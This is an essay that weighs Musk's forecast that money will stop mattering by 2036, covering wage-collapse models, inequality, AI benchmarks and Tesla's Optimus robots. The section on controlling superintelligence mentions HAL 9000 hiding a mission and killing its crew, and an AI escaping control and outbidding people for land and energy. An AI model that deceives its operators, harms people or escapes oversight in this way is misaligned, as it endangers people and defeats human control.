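The Daily Economy's *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless* argues that wages could cease to be the main way people get goods, and that this would change where incomes come from without ending money. If machines did all the labour, Musk's database would lose its entries for wages but keep those for rents and concert tickets.

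Firms would find it harder than households to do without a unit of account. Suppose a mining company promises a robot maker 5,000 tonnes of copper for next March, and the mine floods. A court has to decide what the mining company owes instead. Prices let it add the cost of replacement copper to the loss on robots the factory couldn't deliver, which would otherwise have no common measure. A single owner of the mine and the factory could do without payments between them, but would still have to compare this use of copper with others.

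AI agents, programs that act and make deals on someone's behalf, would also have reason to use money. Suppose one agent runs a data centre and needs electricity tonight. Another has full batteries but won't need computing until Thursday, and meanwhile needs a spare part from a third. They could barter through a chain of promises, but it would be simpler to use a token that all three accept. A column in the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, suggests that money may increasingly move between machines. Agents with the same owner and goals could just share what they had, but agents with different owners would each need a reason to give up their resources, and a superintelligent agent would presumably bargain harder than a human one.

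Future money might look nothing like today's. Anastasia Baboshkina, an economist at the Financial University in Moscow, told the site Актуальные комментарии in October 2026 that AI may automate payments, but that a new way of paying doesn't end money's functions. She expects money to survive in digital form, built into the platforms people use.

Existing debts are more a legal problem than a technical one. Someone who took out a 30-year mortgage of $300,000 in 2026 has agreed to make payments until 2056, which is 20 years after the date Musk gave *The Economist*. If prices and wages halve in the meantime, as they might in the deflation he expects, the borrower will have to work twice as many hours to make each payment. If wages vanish, the borrower may have nothing to pay with. The bank may by then have little use for dollars, but it would have good reason to want the house, because the land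 under it would still be scarce. A parliament or a court would have to decide who keeps the house by cancelling the loan, converting it into something else or enforcing it.

Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, argues that people save as a hedge against an uncertain future, and that nobody knows whether the future Musk predicts will arrive. Savings would lose one of their main purposes if food, housing and care in old age were reliably free. Schrager makes this argument despite being optimistic about AI and having money in an index fund that will gain if the economy does well.

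Mises Wire's *Elon Musk Claims Money Will Become Irrelevant. Is He Right?* takes the point about uncertainty much further, concluding that money cannot become irrelevant, however advanced technology gets. It argues that people hold money because they can't know what they will want tomorrow, and that they will never be able to know this because they can't know today what they will have learned by then. That conclusion goes too far, because the argument still depends on scarcity. Uncertainty is a reason to hold money only if some of the things people might want will have a price. Someone who doesn't know whether they will want soup or steak tomorrow needs no cash if both will be free.

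In July 2026, the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that if money won't matter in 2036, Musk should pledge to give his fortune of about $1 trillion to charity by then. *A Nobel economist challenged Elon Musk to donate his entire $1T fortune* (Lake, 2026) reports that Musk said he was "actually going to do something along these lines" but gave no details. Someone certain that money would be useless in 2036 could make the pledge without giving up any future purchases. However, Musk would lose control of his companies, so a refusal wouldn't prove that he doubts his forecast.

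### Keynes and the needs that people can satisfy

Two years before Robbins's book, John Maynard Keynes (1930) argued in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that humanity could solve its economic problem, or nearly solve it, within a hundred years if there were no important wars and no great increase in population. He expected living standards in the richer countries to rise between fourfold and eightfold over that period. People might work 15 hours a week, he thought, mostly because they would be unhappy with nothing to do.

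Keynes divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs makes them feel superior to others. He accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then turn their energies to other things.

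This doesn't contradict Robbins, because by the economic problem Keynes meant the struggle for subsistence, which a society can win, while Robbins meant having to choose, which continues after everybody has enough to eat. Keynes therefore supports the milder reading of Musk's claim, that money will matter less to people, but gives little support to the stronger one. He hoped that a rich society would come to see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", but he didn't predict that people would stop using money.

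His two classes also leave out desires for scarce things that don't come from wanting to be superior. A retired couple may want a home by the sea because they like swimming before breakfast, even if nobody would envy them for it. There may still be too little coast to satisfy that desire. So even if people stopped competing for status, some of the scarcity that Hirsch described would remain.

More output also hasn't brought the leisure that Keynes expected. Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, calls the prediction badly wrong. Musk can fairly reply that the machines of Keynes's time helped people to work, while his own would replace them. That may answer the doubt about leisure, but coastal land would still be scarce.

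### Could a superintelligence do without prices?

The other reply is that a superintelligence could work out who should have what. Economists argued about a similar idea for decades in the socialist calculation debate. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist government couldn't plan a modern economy rationally. If the state owned all the factories and machines, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no market prices and planners couldn't tell which way of making something was cheapest.

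Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, credited Mises with pointing out the problem but answered that planners could set prices themselves and adjust them by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. Hayek wrote his 1945 essay largely in response to Lange. Mises had also worried that people under socialism would lack incentives, as Econlib explains, but Hayek argued that planners would fail even if everyone worked hard, because they would lack the information. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell later replied to Hayek that modern computers had made planning feasible.

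Hayek accepted that finding the best use of resources is a matter of logic once somebody has all the facts, but he argued that nobody can collect them. More computing power alone doesn't answer that objection. If Musk's robots did all the mining, shipping and baking, however, a half-empty vessel would appear in the machines' records instead of being known only to a shipper, and one system could read all those records. Hayek's argument about production would then lose much of its force, at least where the machines shared their records.

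Even a highly intelligent AI might struggle to learn how much people want things without prices. A household may not know how much it cares about living by the sea until it has to give something up for it. If households can ask for a seaside home without giving anything up, they can all tell the AI that it means everything to them. The AI could instead watch how they behave and notice who goes to the beach every weekend. But once people learned that beach trips counted, they would take more of them, and some would object to being watched. The AI would also have to decide whether a sailor's pleasure in living by the sea matters more than the health of a child with asthma. The economist Lionel Robbins said that a planner without prices has to rely on its own valuations instead of those of consumers and producers, and this would be true of an AI however intelligent it was.

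The AI could get around this by giving everyone 100 points a year to divide among the things that are still scarce. A household that put 80 points on a seaside home would have only 20 left for concerts and a flat near the opera, so it would have a reason not to exaggerate how much it wanted the home. If people couldn't save the points or pass them on, the points would not be a store of value or a means of exchange between people, and Musk could reasonably say that money had gone. But the AI would still be charging prices in points, and if it let people save or trade them, the points would be money, as balances of kilowatt-hours would be.

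## The case that abundance might not reach most people

An AI that gave everyone 100 points a year would share scarce things fairly only because everyone got the same number, but the income from real machines may go mostly to their owners. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, raised this problem in July 2026, soon after Musk told *The Economist* that money won't matter in 2036. Khosla replied on X that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Many people online made fun of Musk, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, but Khosla accepted that machines could produce such abundance and questioned whether everyone would necessarily benefit.

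In his reply, he linked to *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, an essay he published in 2024 through his firm, Khosla Ventures. In it he warns of a world in which "a small elite thrives while the rest face economic instability", especially in a democracy without strong policy. He doesn't expect this to happen. He argues that Western capitalism exists by permission of voters, so they can insist on a share of the gains. He worries much more about losing the AI race to China.

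Khosla told Fortune (2026) in March that labour makes up about $15 trillion of American output and that most of that will go away. The part of US national income paid to people for work, known as the labour share, has been around 60% for over a century. If it fell towards zero, most families would lose their main source of income, however much the machines produced.

### What limits a wage when a machine can do the job

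Suppose a warehouse pays a packer $20 an hour, and a robot that packs equally well goes on sale for $40,000. The robot lasts five years and works 4,000 hours a year, so its price comes to $2 per hour of work. Electricity, repairs and interest add another $2. The warehouse has no reason to pay a human packer more than $4 an hour. If the robot's price halves, the limit drops to $3.

Until now, a packer competing with a robot that costs $4 an hour could look for a job that no machine could do. If machines can do every job, the cost of automating each job limits its wage, and workers do best in whatever job is most expensive to automate. Wages would not fall to zero, because robots would still cost something to make and run. A person could undercut the robot by working for $3.50 an hour, but might not be able to pay the rent.

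The same example shows how the labour share can fall while output rises. In a town where 1,000 workers and 9,000 robots do the same work and each brings in $4 an hour, total income is $40,000 an hour, and the workers get 10% of it. If the owners then build another 90,000 robots, and there is as much useful work for each new robot as for the earlier ones, the town's income rises to $400,000 an hour at unchanged prices. The workers still earn $4,000 an hour between them, which is now 1% of the total.

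The gains would probably reach shareholders first. The Chinese economist Xi Chunying (2026), in *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟*, considers a company that replaces nine of its ten employees with AI agents. The saved wages could fund lower prices or a raise for the remaining employee, but Xi thinks that at first they more often become profit and raise the share price. Competition may later lead the company to pass the savings on to customers.

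### Two models of full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) trace how an economy might get to this point. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. They divide work into small tasks of varying complexity and assume that machines can handle more complex ones every year. They also assume that the tasks complement each other, as ovens and dough do in a bakery. Extra ovens are of little use without more dough, so when machines take over some tasks, people who can do the rest become more valuable.

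Automation therefore raises wages at first. But as the list of tasks that only people can do gets shorter, the same number of workers crowd into fewer tasks. Eventually some of them have to work at tasks that machines do equally well, and all wages drop to what a machine earns. From then on, output follows a simple formula:

Y = A(K + L)

Y is output, K is the quantity of machines, L is the quantity of labour, and A is what one unit of either produces. Each unit earns A, so the labour share is L/(K + L), as in the town with the robots. This share approaches zero as K grows.

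In one of their numerical examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, to the level they would be at without any automation. Output by then is eleven times what it would be without automation, and workers receive one eleventh of it. Because wages collapse so late, good wages and low unemployment today are weak evidence that the collapse won't happen.

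Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks that machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | Rise steadily |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many within a few years, with some always left to people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

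Output grows about 2% a year under business as usual, and eventually 18% a year in the two AGI scenarios. Wages recover in the fourth scenario because owners keep building machines, which makes people relatively scarcer as long as some tasks need a person. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

Their main model has a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the machines. When wages collapse, this household gets richer because it gains more as an owner than it loses as a worker. The model shows how income divides between work and capital, but it can't show whether anyone becomes poor, because that depends on how many real households own machines.

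Wages do better in some extensions of the model. If AI also speeds up research, productivity rises, and wages rise with it even after full automation. Wages could also keep growing if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, for people. But when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it a 10% share of output, wages peak after about ten years and then decline, even in the business-as-usual scenario.

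The Yale economist Restrepo is less pessimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). His main assumptions are that computers with enough computing power will eventually be able to do any kind of work, including physical work through machines they control, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. A person's wage then depends on how much computing power it would take to replace them, just as the packer's wage depends on the price of the robot.

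Restrepo distinguishes work that would hold back growth if there were too little of it, such as producing energy, from work that would not, such as arts and crafts. Machines eventually take over all of the first kind, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some of the second kind may be left to people because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. Fortune reported this as a prediction that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility". Leaving this work to people wouldn't bring rising wages, since a machine would replace any potter who charged more than the machine cost.

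Restrepo expects labour's share of income to approach zero. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second, and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21 now and perhaps 10^54 in the very long run. Eight billion brains would equal less than a trillionth of a trillionth of that long-run total. But on the same estimates, computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match those brains, so labour's share could take a long time to get close to zero.

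He also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before AGI. Some of them could move to a region without AI, produce things the old way and earn at least what they used to, so they would stay in the AI economy only if its wages were at least as good. This is persuasive if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, but if farmland is scarce too, the people in that region would have to outbid robot owners for it.

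Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would rise even if it didn't. He says people own land just as they own their labour. But many people own no land, and tenants don't gain from higher rents. Some workers, such as translators whose last difficult task has just been automated, could be much worse off even if total wages rose.

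The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power, and the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model also ends at the wage people would earn without automation. But most workers would compare their pay with last year's, and Restrepo accepts that total wages could drop suddenly at times if computing power is plentiful and better algorithms arrive in jumps.

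### Inequality when capital replaces labour

If wages become a tiny part of income, whether someone is rich will depend on what they own. Philip Trammell, a Stanford economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who questioned Imas, examine the consequences in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

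Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich bought more hammers, each one earned less and the carpenter's labour became more valuable. Accumulating capital therefore raised wages and limited inequality. But if robots can swing the hammers, extra capital stays useful and no longer has these effects.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same rate of return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini ever recorded for a country is 0.63,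 in South Africa in 2014.

The outcome could be more unequal than that, because the poorer half of Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to making robots or chips. The richest investors can also buy into private companies that ordinary savers can't, and such companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich continued to save at a higher rate and earn higher returns, inequality would keep rising.

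In a milder version, each person's share of wealth would stay fixed. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander summarises an essay by No Set Gauge arguing that everyone would have an equally good AI investment adviser and so earn the same return. Nobody could catch up by working hard or founding a company, because AI would do both better, but the rich wouldn't pull further ahead either.

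Even extreme inequality need not mean poverty if the economy grows enough. Suppose 1% of people receive 96% of the world's income and the rest share what is left equally, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.95. With the tenfold growth that Musk calls conservative, average income would be about $150,000 a year, but each person in the other 99% would get only about $6,000, less than half of today's world average. With the thousandfold growth that he associates with meeting every material need, each of them would get about $600,000.

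For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by importing machines and methods that make their plentiful labour more productive. But if robots can sew shirts anywhere, a clothing company has no reason to open a factory where wages are low. If the American government paid an income to Americans, it wouldn't help a former textile worker in Bangladesh, so the income wouldn't be universal in the sense Musk's prediction seems to require.

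Trammell and Patel think only heavy, globally coordinated taxes on capital could contain inequality. The economist Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a labour share of exactly zero is a special case, and that taxes on capital would hurt workers before that point is reached. His objection is strongest in the years when people still do a good deal of the work, because better machines raise their wages. It barely addresses what to do if wages collapse anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, criticises Trammell and Patel's essay for its unstated assumptions, including that the world will go on supporting human beings at all.

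### Firms and states that no longer need people

Governments have redistributed income before, but in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) question whether they would still have enough reason to if AI and robots did most of the work. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because neither can function without them. Firms need workers, who can strike. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have an interest in schools, hospitals and a reasonable amount of consent. This everyday dependence may matter even more than elections.

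AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens without anyone planning it. A company that replaces its staff may only be trying to keep up with a cheaper rival, and a government that automates its tax office may only want to save money. But if most revenue came from taxes on AI companies, the government would no longer need a healthy, educated workforce to fund it. Rulers also know that police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd of their neighbours. If machines did the policing, rulers would have less to fear from protest.

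Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which fund themselves from sources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because Norway, which Khosla cites as an example of oil wealth bringing prosperity, is still a democracy. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so the institutions a country has before the wealth arrives seem to matter a great deal.

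Companies' need for customers might not keep most people from becoming penniless. American consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, but companies could sell rockets to rich owners instead, and AI companies could buy chips and power stations from one another. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that almost all economic activity might eventually serve the operations of AI systems. Such an economy could grow very fast while making hardly anything for ordinary people.

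In the milder outcome they describe, people live well on investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces and how the state is run. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Entertainment could still be abundant, even for people who can't afford heating.

A universal high income would prevent hardship for as long as the government paid it. But it would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. The government could threaten to stop paying anyone who joined a protest, and protesters would have no wages to fall back on. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues say redistribution shifts the problem from the economy to the state.

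They offer mechanisms and historical comparisons, not measurements, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If mass unemployment led to unrest or a financial crisis, investment in AI might stop before people had lost their influence.

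### Whether people would control a superintelligence

So far the owners of the machines have been human, but Musk doubts that humans will stay in charge. He told Isaacson it was hard to imagine people controlling digital intelligence a million times as great as all biological intelligence, according to 凤凰网.

Musk's comparison of people with chimpanzees in the forest offers little reassurance about people's incomes. Humans leave most wild chimpanzees alone, but they also clear chimpanzees' forests for farms and timber, and they don't provide the animals with a high standard of living. Musk has predicted that AI will care only about power and matter. Such an AI might want the same land and energy that people need.

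Musk wants developers to make AI truthful as well as curious. According to 虎嗅网, he thinks training a model to accept contradictory claims could drive it insane. His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the astronauts to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them. It satisfies both orders by killing the crew and delivering their bodies.

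Even a truthful and curious AI might not provide a universal high income. A zoologist fascinated by chimpanzees may watch them for years and try to protect them, but doesn't build them houses. An AI might also find a few thousand people as interesting as eight billion.

In July, *The Economist* asked Musk whether he still saw a 10% to 20% chance that killer robots would end humanity, and he didn't dispute the figure. According to 华尔街见闻, he said he would board a rocket with those odds of exploding, because he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to and could at least try to make a bad result less likely. In a podcast that 凤凰网 reported on in December, he again said the chance of superintelligence destroying all or nearly all humans is not zero.

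Musk's prediction can therefore come true only if people keep control of superintelligence and those in control share what it produces, or if it escapes their control and chooses to look after everyone. Research that makes AI more obedient helps people keep control, but a perfectly obedient AI would also let Khosla's small elite keep everything.

### Reasons to expect that plenty would spread

Falling prices would help anyone who had some money. Khosla told Fortune that prices will be very low and that by 2040 an income of $30,000, or maybe even $10,000, will buy a lot. The packer whose wage falls from $20 to $4 an hour would be twice as well off if all prices fell by 90%. But prices won't all fall by the same amount. If $6 of the original $20 went on rent and the rent stays the same, the packer can't pay it out of $4, even if everything else is free. Someone with no money would benefit only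 from things that became free.

Voters could demand a share, as Khosla expects. Most of them would gain from redistribution if a small minority owned nearly all the machines. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier to justify, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and because the public tends to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. However, owners could move their investments abroad more easily when a robot factory can operate anywhere. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, voters would also have to act while governments still needed them. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse late, so many voters might not see the need in time.

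Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive after labour loses its value. They argue that people can also have power by being able to cause damage, and that AI may give more people that ability, for instance by making it easier to engineer a virus. They suggest that a society could find a safer way to spread real power widely, but don't say what it would be.

Owners might also share because it would cost them little. If robots could feed a city for the price of one restaurant meal, an owner would gain almost nothing by refusing, because people without incomes couldn't have paid anyway. One generous owner would be enough, since a donated robot could build more robots.

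This is a good argument about anything that costs almost nothing. But the new robots would need metal, electricity and somewhere to work, and an owner who wanted those for a data centre or a settlement on Mars would give up something valuable by providing them. A low cost also doesn't always lead to a low price. Some patented pills cost a few cents to make and sell for hundreds of dollars, because enough buyers can pay. And people who live on an owner's generosity have no right to support next year, as they would if they owned some of the robots.

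## Can AI and humanoid robots do most human work?

Robots must be able to do the work before it matters whether their owners would share what the robots make. Musk's argument depends on AI doing all the thinking that production requires and robots doing all the physical work. As of December 2026, AI can complete a large part of some kinds of office work, but Tesla's humanoid robots still spend most of their time in tests.

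### Paid projects on a computer

The best evidence on office work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test made mostly of jobs that freelancers had already done for pay. The researchers bought past projects from people on Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers, and added some from elsewhere. The 240 projects include architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, the files needed for the job and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

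An AI agent gets the same brief and files as a professional. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects, about six of them. One common fault was unfinished work, such as a video that ran eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. Some agents drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Agents did better at making logos, writing reports and separating a singer's voice from the backing music.

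Thirteen months later, the figure had risen to 41.3%, meaning that an AI agent could satisfy clients on about two projects in five. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that score for the model Anthropic released in November 2026, compared with 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A business could save money with such an agent even though it fails more often than it succeeds, because a client could let the AI try first and hire a person if the result was poor. The evaluators took only 11 minutes on average to judge a piece of work, but a real client would take longer without a professional's version to compare it with. The projects that AI can complete may also be worth less than average. Manus succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but those accounted for only 1.2% of the total value.

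Mazeika and colleagues excluded several kinds of work that matter for Musk's argument: physical labour, work with a client such as tutoring, teamwork such as project management, and jobs whose results take a long time to appear. They also made sure that every brief contained enough information to finish the job, which many office workers rarely get. An office manager whose boss asks for "something nicer for the reception area" may spend more time finding out what the boss wants than ordering the furniture. The researchers acknowledge that an AI that scored 100% could still do worse than people on work outside the test.

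Mazeika and colleagues also discuss the human calculators whom Musk mentioned at the White House. Those people could move to other work because an electronic calculator couldn't do that work. An AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they arose, so the history of the calculator is a poor reason to expect that jobs will merely change.

### Tasks that take a person days

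METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. It gives skilled people and AI models the same tasks, most of them in software, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. For example, a model with a two-hour time horizon would fix about half of the software faults that take a programmer two hours to find and fix, regardless of how long the model takes.

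The longest time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours by November 2026 for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028. Some accounts give higher estimates for current models, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the latest ones as able to finish about a working week's tasks.

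The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis but allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR's human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

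The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a person. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The recent gains came on longer tasks, where difficulty does rise with time, so this finding doesn't make them look smaller.

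A more serious limitation is that the tasks cover only a small part of human work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart covers programming and AI research and doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace. Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead. For example, a program may pass every automatic test but be so badly organized that no colleague would want to maintain it.

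AI does best at checkable work because developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning. In this process, a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever succeeded. A computer can check within seconds whether a program runs or an equation balances, but it can't check whether a research project was worth starting, which even people might not know for years.

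METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are getting better at this kind of work too. A year earlier, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

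Companies that use AI in their own research see the same difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that delivers models to users. These are ordinary tasks that staff wanted done, and are much shorter than 27 hours.

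In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such figures to argue that popular forecasts are far too optimistic. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI with estimates that extend METR's results to newer models. The estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. This gap is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a one-year time horizon could replace an employee for a year. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March and doubled in seven months.

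AI might also speed up its own development. A heavily redacted METR study from November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. If so, AI's remaining weaknesses in office work may not last long. On present trends, AI could plausibly, by the end of the decade, do most computer work that has a clear brief and a checkable result. There is much less evidence about work that consists of deciding what to do or dealing with people.

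### Tesla's Optimus and its rivals

AI models are also getting better at controlling robots in simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. But simulated parts such as fingers don't wear out, and Musk's argument depends on physical robots, whose parts do.

Tesla builds Optimus in Fremont, California, where it used to make its Model S and Model X cars. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, cites a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. Managers want more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 and eventually about 20,000. Tesla told investors in its October update that production had started but gave no target for output, according to EconoTimes'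 *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

Most of these robots don't yet do a job, and Tesla uses them for testing, training and collecting data. A few work in supervised areas of its factories, where engineers program them for particular tasks. Lambert adds that Tesla plans to sell a different version, which will have to meet stricter durability standards.

*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk now expects Tesla to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, first for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. In December Musk gave about the same date for large-scale production, according to *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Fremont line should then be able to make a million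 robots a year.

Musk claims no competitor is close to Tesla, but Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, owned by Hyundai, look at least as far along. He also says every company making humanoid robots is struggling with the same problems with hands, durability and AI. The delays therefore seem to come more from the difficulty of the task than from anything specific to Tesla.

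Even a million robots a year would be far too few to meet Musk's timetable. In July 2026 he forecast between 100 million and 1 billion humanoid robots within five years, according to iProfesional's *Elon Musk proyecta una economía dominada por la IA* (2026). If the Fremont line ran at full capacity from the start of 2028, it would make 3.5 million by mid-2031. Reaching even 100 million would take nearly 30 such lines running at full capacity from the same date. Robots that build robots could close the gap much faster, but Tesla is currently moving human workers from its car lines to build Optimus.

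### Why robots lag behind software

Hands are the hardest part of the hardware. On Tesla's October call with investors, Musk said that a robot's fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and that robots can't heal as human skin does. A Tesla engineer on the same call said that the robot's custom gears also raise concerns about reliability.

A robot's hourly cost depends heavily on how long it lasts. The packing robot described earlier costs $40,000 and works for 20,000 hours, so its price comes to $2 an hour. Musk said that Tesla has to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month. If the packing robot wore out that quickly, it would work only about 333 hours, and its price would come to $120 an hour, six times the wage of the human packer. If only its hands wore out every month and a new pair cost $2,000, that would add $6 an hour to the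 $4 that the robot already costs to buy and run. At $10 an hour it would still be cheaper than a person, but too expensive for its products to be given away.

A robot also has to handle situations it hasn't encountered before. A factory can bring the same part to the same place thousands of times a day, which suits a machine with a fixed program. In a home, the laundry may be on the floor or still in a suitcase. Small errors also add up. If doing the laundry takes 20 separate actions and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 82% of the time. An owner may prefer to do the laundry themselves if the robot gets something wrong in nearly one load in five.

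Training could reduce those errors, but developers lack the data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, whereas hardly anyone has recorded how hard to grip a wet plate. Tesla's cars collect data while their owners drive them, but Optimus has no such fleet. Lambert reports that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

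If 20,000 robots each practised for 20 hours a day, they would accumulate 400,000 hours of practice daily, more than three times the waking hours in a person's first 20 years. Whether this would be enough depends on how varied the practice is, since a robot that has folded the same towel a million times may still have trouble with a fitted sheet. Musk also said Tesla is still working through problems with the design of the robot's AI, so more data alone may not be enough.

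Power is probably an easier problem. A humanoid robot has to carry its battery, unlike a robot arm that plugs into the wall. A robot that uses 500 watts can work for four hours on a 2-kilowatt-hour battery. A battery twice as large would last less than twice as long, because carrying the extra weight would use some of the extra energy. But a factory can swap batteries or keep spare robots, so short battery life makes robots more expensive without making them useless.

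### Musk's earlier forecasts and his financial interest

Musk has been predicting dates for new technology for at least 15 years. GeekWeek's *Pieniądze przestaną istnieć do 2036 r. Elon Musk zapowiada raj bez pracy*, a Polish article, compares several of these predictions with what happened. The table also includes a forecast for Optimus that Musk posted on X in July 2024.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
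|---|---|---|
| 2011 | A person on Mars in 10 to 12 years | Nobody has gone |
| October 2015 | Fully self-driving cars in about three years | Consumers still couldn't buy a fully self-driving Tesla in 2026 |
| 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had 42 registered in Texas in May 2026 |
| July 2024 | High production of Optimus for other companies, "hopefully" in 2026 | Musk now expects the first deliveries to them around the end of 2027 |

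In June 2016 Musk called self-driving an essentially solved problem, and in November 2018 he expected full autonomy the following year. He kept changing the date, as he has with his prediction that money will end.

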